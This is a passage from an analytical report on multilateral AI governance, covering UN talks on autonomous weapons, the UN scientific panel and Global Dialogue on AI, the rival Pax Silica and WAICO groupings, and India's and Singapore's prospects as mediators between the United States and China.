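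It is less clear how much the majority lost. "Elaborate" is not necessarily a weak word. In 2019, at Russia's own suggestion, the General Assembly set up a committee to "elaborate" a convention on cybercrime, and the committee produced a binding treaty five years later. Losing the word "protocol" and any indication of what the instrument should contain mattered more. The members will decide whether the instrument is binding only after they have drafted it, and one objection will again be enough to stop them.

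Officials and campaigners judged the result differently. The Associated Press's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, who called it a "significant achievement" but also spoke of a glass half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules. In The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*, a diplomat who took part said that the military powers had put many obstacles in the way of a protocol, but "at least it remains a possibility". That seems about right, because the new mandate is a small advance on the old one, which covered only "elements" of an instrument.

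### Leaving the room: landmines and cluster bombs

The majority would have more bargaining power if it could make a treaty outside the CCW. In the example, if such a treaty were worth 4 to the majority, it would no longer accept an offer of 2, and Russia would have to concede more or let the others write a treaty without it. But this is a threat only if Russia minds such a treaty, so it matters whether earlier treaties made outside the CCW affected the states that did not join them.

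Governments have taken negotiations outside the CCW for this reason before. In May 1996 its members revised their rules on landmines but would not ban anti-personnel mines, which explode when a person steps on them. That October Canada invited willing governments to sign a ban within 14 months. The South African diplomat Jacob Selebi chaired the final negotiations in Oslo in September 1997, where a two-thirds vote could settle disputes. The United States asked for a delay and an exception for the Korean Peninsula. The conference refused, and the United States did not join the treaty. That December, 122 states signed it in Ottawa. After CCW members failed to agree in 2006 to negotiate on cluster bombs, Norway used the same approach, and the resulting "Oslo Process" produced a ban in 2008.

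The landmine treaty now has about 160 members, but China, India, Pakistan, Russia and the United States have never joined. Some non-members still changed their conduct. Legal trade in anti-personnel mines almost ended, and the number of countries producing them fell from more than 50 to around a dozen. The United States has hardly used such mines since the Gulf War of 1991, and in 2014 it ruled out using them anywhere except Korea. These changes were not all due to the treaty, since Congress had already banned exports in 1992. The campaign against mines probably influenced both the American policy and the treaty.

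The ban influenced several countries outside the treaty while they had little need for mines, but this restraint was weakest where mines were most useful. India and Pakistan mined their border in 2001 and 2002. Russia has laid mines on a huge scale in Ukraine since 2022, and the United States supplied anti-personnel mines to Ukraine in 2024, even though Ukraine belongs to the treaty. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland then left the treaty, citing the threat from Russia.

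### The nuclear ban treaty

In 2017 a group of states, most of them developing countries, negotiated a treaty banning nuclear weapons. The UN conference where they met could decide by vote, and it adopted the treaty by 122 votes to 1, with 1 abstention. The treaty came into force in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined. None of them has nuclear weapons, and no nuclear-armed state attended the talks.

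There is no good evidence that the treaty has changed any arsenal. China's has grown quickly since 2017, and the other nuclear states are modernising theirs. Some banks and pension funds have stopped investing in companies that make nuclear weapons. In 2020 the United States urged governments that had ratified the treaty to withdraw, which suggests it disliked the stigma. But a government can dislike a treaty without changing its forces, and the nuclear states regard these weapons as essential to their security.

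### Would the same method work for autonomous weapons?

Autonomous weapons are closer to nuclear weapons than to landmines in how much military powers want them. Deen quotes Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, calling drones "the biggest battlefield innovation in a generation". Human pilots still control most drones. According to activists cited by the Associated Press, armed drones have struck targets independently in some conflicts but are not yet in wide use. Supporters of an early treaty can point to the CCW's 1995 protocol, which banned blinding lasers before armies came to rely on them. That comparison will be harder to make if autonomy spreads through armed forces by 2028.

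Compliance would also be harder to check than with mines. Inspectors can count a stockpile of mines and watch its destruction. But a software update may let a piloted drone choose its own targets without changing its appearance. Members might suspect each other of cheating, and would have even less chance of shaming a non-member that denied using autonomous attacks.

A treaty negotiated outside the consensus forum could still affect the market. If the 76 states that were ready to negotiate refused to buy weapons that attack people without human control, manufacturers in countries such as Türkiye and Israel might design versions that keep an operator in charge. The treaty could also set definitions that other governments later adopt. But the largest buyers and some current supporters would stay out. Pakistan, for example, is unlikely to give up these weapons if India keeps them.

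Løvold thinks governments that want binding rules must now pursue them elsewhere. Rauf thinks the choice depends on whether the 2027 and 2028 talks produce anything and, if they don't, whether the pro-treaty states are willing to leave. Waiting has some advantages, since the new mandate gives the majority two years to agree on a full draft that it could take to another forum. The majority would be wise to prepare for that openly. Russia has shown by fighting over single words that it cares somewhat about what the CCW adopts, even though it could decline to join a new protocol. It may therefore care somewhat about a treaty with a hundred signatures, though the landmine case suggests it would not give up a weapon it was using.

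### Wider texts on military AI

Governments have also written broader texts about the military use of AI, none of them binding. In November 2025 the General Assembly's disarmament committee approved a resolution on AI in the military domain by 166 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. It approved another, on the risks of using AI in the command and control of nuclear weapons, by 115 to 8, with 44 abstentions. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that the United States and Russia opposed the resolutions. Although the second resolution was not binding, 52 governments declined to support it, probably because it concerned the weapons on which the nuclear states and their allies depend.

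A separate series of summits on responsible military AI began in The Hague in 2023, where the United States and China both endorsed a general call to action. At the second summit, in Seoul in 2024, China declined to support a more specific document. At the third, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and neither the United States nor China did. These summits had no consensus rule, so no country, including the two leading AI powers, could stop others from signing.

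## The UN scientific panel and the Global Dialogue on AI

Civilian AI has a separate forum at the UN, and small states have done much of the drafting and chairing there. In September 2024 governments agreed in the Global Digital Compact, a UN declaration on technology policy, to create a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue on governing it. Costa Rica and Spain led the negotiations over the details, and the General Assembly adopted the resulting resolution without a vote on 26 August 2025. The resolution, the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), set up a panel of 40 experts who serve for three years and report annually, and a dialogue of up to two days a year that alternates between Geneva and New York.

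### Who would choose the experts

Costa Rica and Spain consulted governments in January and February 2025, according to the United Nations' *Elements Paper for the terms of reference and modalities* (2025). They published a first draft in March. Hi-Network's *Zero draft resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* (2025) summarises that draft, under which the Secretary-General would have appointed a committee of 20 experts, alongside a second body of 40 members. In May the two countries proposed a single panel of 40 and a separate committee to appoint it. CADE's *Revised draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI* reports that governments would have elected half of that committee and the Secretary-General would have named the rest. In June they dropped the committee and proposed that the Secretary-General hold an open call and recommend 40 names for the General Assembly to appoint, and this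 arrangement was kept.

The disagreement behind these changes was over who would control the panel. According to CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, many developing countries stressed sovereignty and the right of states to shape the panel, while many Western states wanted independent experts chosen on merit. Both sides had reasonable concerns, since government nominees might repeat official positions and UN staff might overlook countries with few well-known AI researchers.

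In a letter to the other delegations on 4 June, Chan Valverde and Gómez Hernández (2025), the two ambassadors in charge, wrote that they had combined other governments' edits with "bridging proposals" of their own. In another letter on 17 July, they put a fourth revision under a "silence procedure" until 1 p.m. the next day, meaning they would treat the text as agreed unless a government objected by then. This procedure makes it harder for a government to hold up a text out of mere reluctance. At least one government presumably objected, because the Assembly adopted a different text five weeks later.

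### What the governments traded

The table compares the final text with two of the drafts: the United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities for the Establishment and Functioning* (2025), dated 4 June, and the United Nations draft of 17 July.

| Issue | 4 June | 17 July | Adopted on 26 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government nominations | Secretary-General considers them | Not mentioned | Secretary-General considers them |
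| Panel members from one country | No limit | No limit | Two at most |
| Conflicts of interest | Candidates encouraged to disclose them | Candidates must disclose them | Candidates must disclose them |
| Topics for developing countries | "Capacity gaps" | Access to AI applications, high-performance computing, skills | Same as July |
| Open-source models | Not mentioned | A topic for the dialogue | A topic for the dialogue |
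| Result expected in 2027 | A chapter in a wider UN review | A negotiated declaration | Consultations on "common understandings" |

Speeches on the day of adoption suggest what each bloc had wanted. According to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*, Denmark, speaking for the European Union, said its priorities had been the panel's independence and a dialogue open to companies and civil society. Iraq, speaking for the G77, said it had shown "considerable flexibility" but had not compromised on its core priorities, including capacity-building. The EU got compulsory disclosure, while the G77 got computing and open models onto the agenda, and governments kept some say over who sits on the panel.

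The developing countries got no money. The Secretary-General has to support both bodies "within existing resources", and the resolution only encourages donors to help poorer countries attend. Chatham House's *Can the UN’s new AI governance efforts weather the AI race?* (2025) warned that the UN office running them would apparently depend on voluntary funding, some of it from technology companies. That could weaken the independence the EU had bargained for.

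The panel's remit also narrowed. The March draft, as quoted in comments by the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC, 2025), would have asked it to identify "capacity building gaps and model biases". The final text restricts the panel to summarising and analysing existing research, in reports that may be relevant to policy but may not prescribe it. The panel can therefore collect what others have published about frontier models, but it has no right to test one or enter a laboratory. A mediator between Washington and Beijing would need more independent information than the panel can provide.

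### Why military AI stayed out

The Global Digital Compact covered only non-military technology, and negotiators tightened this limit as they drafted the United Nations resolution. The 24 June draft excluded military AI from the resolution, and by July the exclusion also covered the activities of the panel and the dialogue. The chairs therefore cannot schedule a session on military AI, even if most governments want one.

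CSIS takes the exclusion of military uses as a sign that states prefer to discuss them in separate security forums. Digital Watch's *UNGA Resolution on AI in the military domain* shows that the General Assembly has a parallel text on military AI, which leaves out civilian AI. Military powers had an obvious reason to want this separation, since some weapons forums let a single state block a decision. Costa Rica and Spain would probably have lost their consensus if they had insisted on including military uses.

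The Global Dialogue must exclude military uses of AI, yet a hospital or an army can use the same frontier model to look for software flaws. The Dialogue can still discuss whether the model is safe for civilians to use, but it can do little about either major power's fear that the other will gain a military advantage.

### The United States objects

The United States let the resolution pass in August 2025. A month later, at the Security Council, Michael Kratsios rejected "centralized control and global governance" of AI. The next day, the US government did not attend the dialogue's launch in New York, though Microsoft and Meta took part.

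The Secretary-General's 40 nominees for the panel needed the General Assembly's approval, and in February 2026 the United States asked for a recorded vote. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* records the American view that the panel and the dialogue were a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", and that the UN should concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to the Inquirer, the American delegate also said "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies" open to authoritarian influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

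Replying for the G77, Uruguay's delegate recalled the group's demand for international frameworks that give developing countries a fair part in shaping AI governance, and regretted "that a vote has been called on such an important matter". Mexico also regretted the vote and praised the balance of disciplines and regions among the experts. China wanted the panel to treat capacity-building as a core issue.

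The charge of overreach is weak because the panel can only summarise research. The complaint about selection is stronger. Three UN bodies reviewed more than 2,600 candidates, and governments then had to accept or reject the whole list. Ukraine abstained because it objected to a Russian nominee who, it said, managed a leading state-owned bank. The resolution requires candidates to disclose such ties but does not disqualify those who have them.

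Washington's worry about authoritarian influence also has some basis. Chatham House noted that China had worked with the G77 during the compact negotiations to promote strict sovereignty and non-interference. But an American withdrawal gives China more room to do this, and CSIS saw China as ready to fill the gap. No more than four of the panel's 40 experts can be American or Chinese, so neither country's nationals can dominate it by numbers.

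Few American allies agreed with the objection. Australia, Canada, Israel and South Korea all joined an EU statement welcoming the panel.

### Two days in Geneva

El Salvador's ambassador, Egriselda López, and Estonia's, Rein Tammsaar, chaired the first dialogue on 6 and 7 July 2026 after six months of consultations. According to IT-Online, Tammsaar hoped it would "spark AI's San Francisco moment", a reference to the city where governments signed the UN Charter in 1945. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that delegations from 163 countries attended, with more than 60 ministers and over 1,000 companies, universities and other organisations.

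Developing countries mainly asked for technology, skills and the money to build both. Human rights divided the participants. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a legal analysis, found no reference to rights, dignity or freedom in the G77's statement, and none to human rights in Türkiye's or Japan's. Uruguay mentioned human rights when it spoke for itself but not when it spoke for the G77, so the group's position was evidently narrower than Uruguay's own.

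The same analysis found that governments said very little about which forum should keep AI from endangering peace or security. It concluded that access to technology is the theme most likely to produce commitments. This is probably true, but such commitments would have little direct effect on the race between the United States and China.

López and Tammsaar published an 18-page summary on 8 September. It identifies four areas of emerging convergence, according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*:

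1. AI holds promise for development if governments weigh its risks and build capacity as well as access.
2. Gaps in computing power, data, connectivity and skills still determine which countries can develop and govern AI.
3. Developers and governments must respect human rights throughout an AI system's life, and protect children in particular.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN is a distinctive place to bring them together.

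Almost any government could accept these points, and none of them limits frontier AI. Civil society groups had asked the chairs to include red lines, such as bans on social scoring and on AI that worsens biological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*. The areas of convergence contain no such bans. The chairs acknowledged that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

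Under the resolution, López and Tammsaar could write this summary without getting every government to approve each sentence. No government could block it, whereas any government could block the Geneva text on autonomous weapons. But because governments did not have to approve the summary, it is not binding.

### What the panel has published

The panel presented a preliminary report in Geneva that its members had written in three months, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). Besides warning about safeguards, the report found that nobody has robust ways to evaluate AI agents that act on their own. It also covered AI-generated images of child abuse and the environmental cost of data centres. Chatham House adds that the panel counted more than 40 types of AI governance instrument, most of them voluntary and concentrated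 at the company level.

The panel has since started publishing shorter briefs on specific themes, and its next annual report is due before the second dialogue. The panel's findings on agents could matter for mediation. If neither power can reliably test what its own agents will do, both have a reason to share testing methods despite their other disagreements. An expert body from many countries is a more acceptable source for that message than either rival. So far, there is no sign that the report has changed American or Chinese policy.

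### A Russian draft divides the South

In late November 2026, Russia submitted a draft resolution on AI governance to the General Assembly's Second Committee, which deals with economic questions. The draft affirmed the UN's role in discussing civilian AI, supported the panel and the dialogue, and included a clause on human rights. Burkina Faso, Nicaragua, North Korea and Belarus co-sponsored it, Kommersant reports. Russia's deputy ambassador, Dmitry Chumakov, presented it as a text for states that want a digital future free from the dictates of a few countries and corporations. On its face, the draft was close to what the G77 had been asking for.

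The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57, with 47 abstentions, according to EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which relays the UN's press release. Kommersant reports 42 abstentions, a figure from the Russian side. The full Assembly was due to consider the draft in December.

| Country | Vote | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
| Burkina Faso, Nicaragua, North Korea | Co-sponsors | None reported |
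| Mexico | For | Supports the text, but wants respect for the mandates the panel and dialogue already have |
| Cuba | Not reported | Developing countries need a real part in making and using AI and in setting its rules |
| Zambia | Abstained | No secured funds for developing and least developed countries to take a meaningful part in the second dialogue |
| Paraguay | Against | None reported |

Developing countries were divided in the vote. Two of the 79 votes in favour came from Russia and Belarus, which are outside the G77, so at most 77 came from the group's more than 130 members. Over 50 members must therefore have abstained, voted against or stayed away. Developing countries probably cast most of the abstentions, because the United States, the EU, Britain, Japan and several other rich countries voted against.

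This is an imperfect test of what those governments think about AI. Ireland, speaking for the EU, objected that Russia was trying to influence the 2027 review of the compact before governments had discussed its substance. Canada, Australia and New Zealand said their objections were mainly procedural. The EU had welcomed the panel in February, so its November vote was not against UN work on AI. An African or Latin American government might also have agreed with every paragraph but not wanted to support Russia against the EU.

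Zambia's reason for abstaining stems from the August 2025 bargain, in which the G77 accepted a dialogue without a budget. A small government that cannot pay to send experts gains little from the promise of an equal voice. Mexico came closer to defending the chairs, who would have less to negotiate if a resolution steered the dialogue from outside. Paraguay's reason is harder to guess, though it was the only country to join the United States in voting against the panel in February.

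The February vote was less united than its result suggests. Of the UN's 193 members, 72 did not vote. The EU's members, the countries that joined its statement and Britain number 43, one of which, Ukraine, abstained. If the other 42 all voted in favour, no more than 75 of the votes in favour came from the rest of the membership. So dozens of developing countries did not vote to appoint a panel that their own group had demanded. Small missions miss many votes and some countries lose their vote over unpaid dues, so absences do not show opposition, but they do mean that a mediator could not count on the group's members to vote.

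### What the chairs and drafters achieved

Governments had already promised the panel and the dialogue in 2024, and another pair of ambassadors would presumably have produced something similar. The more particular achievement of Costa Rica and Spain was a text that the United States did not oppose. The American delegation was willing to stand alone on the morning the text was adopted, when it called a vote on a routine resolution about cooperation with the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics, and cast the only vote against. Six months later the United States did oppose the AI panel. Few countries joined the United States, perhaps partly because it had earlier let the panel through.

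The two ambassadors mediated between the G77 and the West over who would choose the experts and what the dialogue would discuss. There is no evidence that they brought the United States and China closer together. The gap between those two governments widened as the forum took shape, because the United States let the resolution pass but later voted against the panel, while China kept supporting both bodies.

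Simon Chesterman, who was principal researcher for the UN's advisory body on AI, doubts that design can make up for a lack of power. In *Architecture Without an Architect?* (2026), he recalls that in 2024 the UN had "no appetite and even less money" for anything ambitious. He also points out that a few private companies decide what frontier AI to build, how fast, and with what safeguards. CSIS similarly judged that the American rejection substantially reduced the dialogue's near-term relevance.

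However, a forum that does not need American consent can outlast American opposition. The panel was created and has reported, which would have been impossible under a consensus rule. The forum could become more useful if Washington changes its mind, much as Oman's channel did when Iran elected a new president. But this comparison is generous to the dialogue, which is a public meeting of 163 delegations that one of the two powers considers illegitimate.

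The second dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs are the ambassadors of South Korea and of Saint Kitts and Nevis, a Caribbean country of about 50,000 people, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Their task is harder than López and Tammsaar's was, because governments must now "agree on common understandings" about priorities for AI governance, to inform the review of the compact in September 2027. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) expects this task to shape the whole process. At that review, the General Assembly may also decide whether the panel and the dialogue continue.

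The need for agreement brings back the problem that the chairs' summary avoided. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) observes that including every country gives the process its legitimacy but makes it hard to get past the lowest common denominator. The new chairs would probably do best to start with child protection and a common format for reporting AI accidents, which American companies could adopt even if their government refused to endorse them. Limits on frontier models would need the US government's support, and neither Saint Kitts and Nevis nor South Korea has much to offer Washington in return.

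## India, Singapore and the rival American and Chinese AI groupings

Several of the states that run the UN dialogue also belong to Pax Silica, an AI grouping led by the United States. Costa Rica, which helped draft the dialogue's founding resolution, joined in late June 2026. So did El Salvador, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the dialogue's meeting in Geneva. South Korea, which will co-chair the next meeting, was a founding member. China launched a rival organisation in July. Most countries have to get their AI from the United States or China, so a country that tries to mediate usually depends on a government it hopes to influence.

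### Pax Silica

The US State Department launched Pax Silica in December 2025 to secure the AI supply chain, from minerals and energy to chips and data centres. Australia, Britain, Israel, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United States signed its declaration at the start, and it had 25 signatories by August 2026, according to ITIF's *Tracking Pax Silica’s Evolution* (2026). *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) lists ten that joined in June: Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, El Salvador, Germany, Greece, Kazakhstan, the Netherlands, Panama and the European Union.

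The *Pax Silica Declaration* is short and not binding. Its signatories promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners to the full stack" of AI technology, meaning every layer from chips to finished applications. They also agree to reduce "excessive dependencies", respond to dumping and overcapacity, and cooperate in enforcing their rules on sensitive technologies. The text does not mention China, although dumping and overcapacity are standard American complaints about Chinese industry. According to The Tribune's *US forms Pax Silica with allies*, the State Department said at the launch that the initiative was "not about isolating others".

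The benefits so far are modest. Signatories get "concierge" help with buying American AI, but their own companies appear to be shut out of the US government's programme for exporting AI packages, according to the Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed*. In July the State Department invited bids for three projects worth between $1 million and $50 million each. Tanner and colleagues describe the design as a platform that would speed up shipments of chips and minerals by recording where they came from, starting with Panama's ports and customs. These records would also help anyone verifying where AI chips end up, but the United States would pay for the system and choose who runs it.

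In June, 35 governments signed a separate *Joint Statement on AI Opportunity Partnership*. It supports "pro-growth" regulation and says the signatories will explore exporting "our AI stack" together. These governments can still ask the two powers for restraint, but they have endorsed one side's view of regulation.

### The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in 2025. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to People's Daily's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) lists Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Laos, Pakistan and Russia among the founders. The number of countries had risen to 38 a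 month later, according to The Next Web's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose*.

WAICO rests on a treaty, so joining it is legally a bigger step than signing the Pax Silica declaration. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later a foreign ministry spokesman, quoted by the Chinese business outlet Yicai, said China was the first to ratify it. He spoke of the organisation as still being set up and said it would focus on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

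China mostly offers models and training. State media say it has committed 5,000 places on AI courses for developing countries. *Token diplomacy* (Capelouto, 2026), a report from Geneva in July, describes Chinese officials and executives pitching open models to ministers from Pakistan, Russia, Zambia and elsewhere. The pitch does not depend on WAICO, since anyone can download these models.

Beijing also wants political support. At the Shanghai conference, Xi Jinping called on countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, evidently referring to American export controls. The State Department told Capelouto in response that Chinese partnerships lead to dependency on Chinese infrastructure and "substandard Chinese technical standards".

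### Has Washington told countries to choose?

Neither the declaration nor the June statement stops a signatory from joining another organisation. The evidence that the United States wants signatories to choose is a draft letter from the State Department to the 35 signatories of the June statement. *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026) describes the letter, which Reuters saw in August 2026. "To be part of everything is to be part of nothing," it said, and a commitment to Pax Silica "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own." An American official told Reuters the point was that "you can't have it both ways". The letter did not name China or WAICO.

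The draft had no date, and Reuters could not find out when the department meant to send it or whether it might change. The Next Web noted later in August that it was still unsent. There has been no public sign since then that Washington has formally made the demand, though the leak probably conveyed much of the warning anyway.

China's embassy replied that politicising technology would "serve no one's interests". *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the state-run Global Times, called the policy coercive and futile. Beijing loses little by this tolerance, because a country in both groupings is a problem mainly for Pax Silica, which wants its members to rely less on China.

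In November ten governments signed another text, the San Francisco Declaration, on protecting sensitive AI technology from unauthorised transfer and misuse. The signatories were Australia, Britain, India, Israel, Japan, Qatar, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United States (Combs, 2026, *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). The declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026).

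| Country | Pax Silica | San Francisco Declaration | WAICO |
|---|---|---|---|
| India | Joined February 2026 | Signed | Not a member |
| Singapore | Founder | Signed | Not known to have joined |
| South Korea | Founder | Signed | Not known to have joined |
| Kazakhstan | Joined June 2026 | Did not sign | Founder |
| Indonesia, Pakistan | Not known to have joined | Did not sign | Founders |

Kazakhstan is the only country known to belong to both groupings. Like Germany and the Netherlands, it did not sign the San Francisco text, so its absence may not be a penalty for belonging to both. India and Singapore, the states analysts most often propose as mediators, have both moved closer to the American side.

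### Chips, cloud services and models

How much pressure either power can apply to a country depends on what that country buys from it. The countries between the United States and China rely largely on American hardware for AI. *India Signs the Pax Silica* (Bhandari, 2026) points out that India's computing power comes from Nvidia and Google chips. India's public AI programme had around 38,000 processors at the start of 2026, while the American company xAI was already running about 200,000 at one site in 2025. China is not yet much of an alternative supplier, because its chipmakers are struggling to meet demand at home.

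Cloud services are similarly concentrated. Amazon, Microsoft and Google received just over 60% of the world's spending on cloud infrastructure in 2025. A ministry that rents computing power from one of them has no hardware of its own to fall back on.

Developers downloaded Alibaba's Qwen models more than three billion times in six months, compared with 418 million downloads of Google's Gemma and 227 million of Meta's Llama during 2026, according to figures from the model-sharing platform Hugging Face cited by The Next Web. That is more than four times the combined total for Gemma and Llama. American models still dominate visits to chatbot sites, because the public mostly uses finished chatbots, while developers download models to build on. Download totals also overstate the number of users, because one company's servers can download the same model thousands of times.

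| What a country uses | Main suppliers | If the supplier's government cuts it off |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | American designers | Existing chips keep working, but the country cannot expand |
| Cloud services | American companies | Service stops at once |
| Models run by the developer | American companies | Service stops at once |
| Downloaded models | Largely Chinese companies | Existing copies keep working, but new versions stop |

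A cut-off is a real possibility. In June 2026 the US government suddenly put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, which Capelouto says caused massive disruption for foreign companies and governments. The restriction lasted from 12 June to 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). Access to Chinese models is not guaranteed either. Reuters reported in August that Beijing was considering limiting foreign access to some of the country's leading models.

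Many governments therefore mix suppliers. Chinese firms built Tanzania's national fibre network with Chinese state loans, but the head of the country's technology commission told Capelouto that "America leads the pack" in AI. Tanzania is developing a national model that local start-ups can combine with either American or Chinese ones. Cameroon is piloting a small model for civil servants on an IBM mainframe.

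A country that left WAICO could still download Qwen, so an American demand that countries choose a side would do little to reduce the use of Chinese models. It would mainly deprive mediators of the diplomatic ties they need with both sides.

### India as a bridge

India is the most obvious candidate for mediator. It belongs to both the Quad, a security partnership with Australia, Japan and the United States, and BRICS, a group of large emerging economies that includes China and Russia. In February 2026 it hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, the first in the global series to be held in a developing country.

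More than 80 countries endorsed the summit's declaration, including China and the United States. That was an achievement, since the United States had refused to sign the declaration of the previous summit, in Paris. India found wording that both powers could sign by including only voluntary measures, much as its ambassador had done with the principles on autonomous weapons in 2018. The American delegation still used the summit to call for "the rejection of global governance for the pursuit of real AI sovereignty" (White House, *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit*, 2026).

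On the summit's last day India signed the Pax Silica declaration. Bhandari explains that it attracted India by offering access to advanced chips, with no licensing requirement attached so far. Earlier, in January 2025, the Biden administration had put India in a second tier of countries that would need licences for such chips, a rule the Trump administration dropped that May. India and the United States had also just reached an interim trade deal that lowered steep American tariffs on Indian goods. There is no evidence that signing was a condition of the deal, but India had good reason to be agreeable during the negotiations.

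Bhandari nevertheless expects India to keep hedging against dependence on the United States. If India excluded Chinese companies from its AI supply chains, it would probably do so for its own reasons, as it did when it limited Huawei's role in its telephone networks. Indian companies may also prefer cheap Chinese hardware to the locally made equipment their government wants them to buy.

India's ties with China are weaker, and it stayed out of WAICO. The Week's opinion piece *The geopolitics of AI* (2026) suggests that security concerns and India's other alignments may be why, and warns that India risks isolation because many other BRICS members joined. The two countries' disputed border and India's ban since 2020 on TikTok and many other Chinese apps give Beijing further reasons to doubt India's impartiality.

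India chairs BRICS in 2026, which lets it set the agenda and draft common statements for a group that includes China. This could help it learn what Beijing would accept. But the United States is not a member, and in 2025 President Trump threatened extra tariffs on countries that sided with BRICS policies he considered anti-American. That year, under Brazil's chairmanship, BRICS issued a statement calling for the UN to take the central role in governing AI. Washington rejects that role for the UN, so an Indian text that satisfied BRICS would be a poor starting point for talks with the Americans.

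India is better placed to connect rich and developing countries on AI than to connect the United States and China. It can argue in the Quad for cheaper access and in the G77 for some attention to safety. China has its own channels to most developing countries, so it does not need India's help.

### Singapore and its research meetings

Singapore's approach is more technical. In April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers and officials from 11 countries, including people from leading American AI companies and Chinese universities. The resulting Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities sorts the open problems into three groups: building trustworthy systems, assessing their risks, and controlling them once they are in use.

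The Consensus also identifies research that rivals could share without losing an advantage. Competing aircraft makers exchange safety information because a crash hurts the whole industry, and AI developers might share methods for measuring risk or checking compliance for the same reason. This helps a mediator prepare by identifying topics that both sides could discuss without giving away their best models. But the Consensus is a list of research questions that commits no government to anything, and neither the American nor the Chinese government is known to have changed a policy because of it.

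Singapore has close ties to both powers. China is its largest trading partner in goods, American companies are its largest foreign investors, and US Navy ships use its port facilities. It has also hosted difficult meetings, including Donald Trump's with Kim Jong Un in 2018. Singapore was a founding member of Pax Silica, but its national AI programme has built a version of its Southeast Asian language model on Alibaba's Qwen. Capelouto counts Singapore among the governments that seem less worried about using Chinese models.

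Singapore's position in the chip trade is delicate. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, Nvidia billed 18% of its sales to customers in Singapore but shipped less than 2% of them there, because many companies handle their purchasing through the city. That is legal, but it made American officials suspect that some chips were going on to China. In February 2025 Singapore charged three men with fraud over servers that may have contained Nvidia chips. Such prosecutions help protect Singapore's reputation in Washington, but they also help enforce the controls that Beijing most wants lifted.

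Singapore has a better claim to speak for small states than for the Global South. It belongs to the G77 and the Non-Aligned Movement, but its output per person is higher than that of the United States. Unlike Zambia, it doesn't need debt relief and can afford to send experts to any meeting it likes. In 1992 it founded the Forum of Small States, which now has more than 100 members at the UN, and in 2024 it and Rwanda published an AI guide for small states.

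Singapore's wealth makes it less suited to representing developing countries but better suited to mediating. A government that does not need aid from either power is harder to buy, and one that can pay good engineers is more likely to understand a frontier model. The bigger obstacle to its mediating is probably its signature on the San Francisco Declaration. American companies might show their systems to inspectors from a country that has promised to protect sensitive technology, but Chinese companies would have reason to suspect that the promise was meant to keep that technology from China.

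### Have these states changed any decision?

*Brokerage in the Black Box* makes the most developed case that countries such as these gain influence from their position. Tran calls them "technological swing states" and argues that they benefit from uncertainty about which technologies and rules will prevail. An early commitment to one bloc could be hard to reverse, so a state keeps more options by waiting. Both powers also have a reason to make concessions, because each has to worry that too much pressure will push the state towards the other.

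Tran uses South Korea as an example of delay. Over half of its semiconductor exports went to China in 2024, while its security depends on the United States. US restrictions on exports of chipmaking tools to China in 2022 threatened the factories that Samsung and SK Hynix run there, but South Korea obtained waivers that let the two companies keep bringing in American tools.

This is the only clear case in the paper of a major power changing a decision. The change protected South Korean factories but did not bring Washington and Beijing closer to an agreement. The United States also had its own reason to grant the waivers, because the two companies make most of the world's memory chips and American firms buy them. In August 2025 Washington announced that it would withdraw the waivers, and it later replaced them with approvals that need renewing every year. Tran also counts South Korea's place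 in the top tier of the January 2025 chip rule as a gain, but Washington scrapped that rule four months later.

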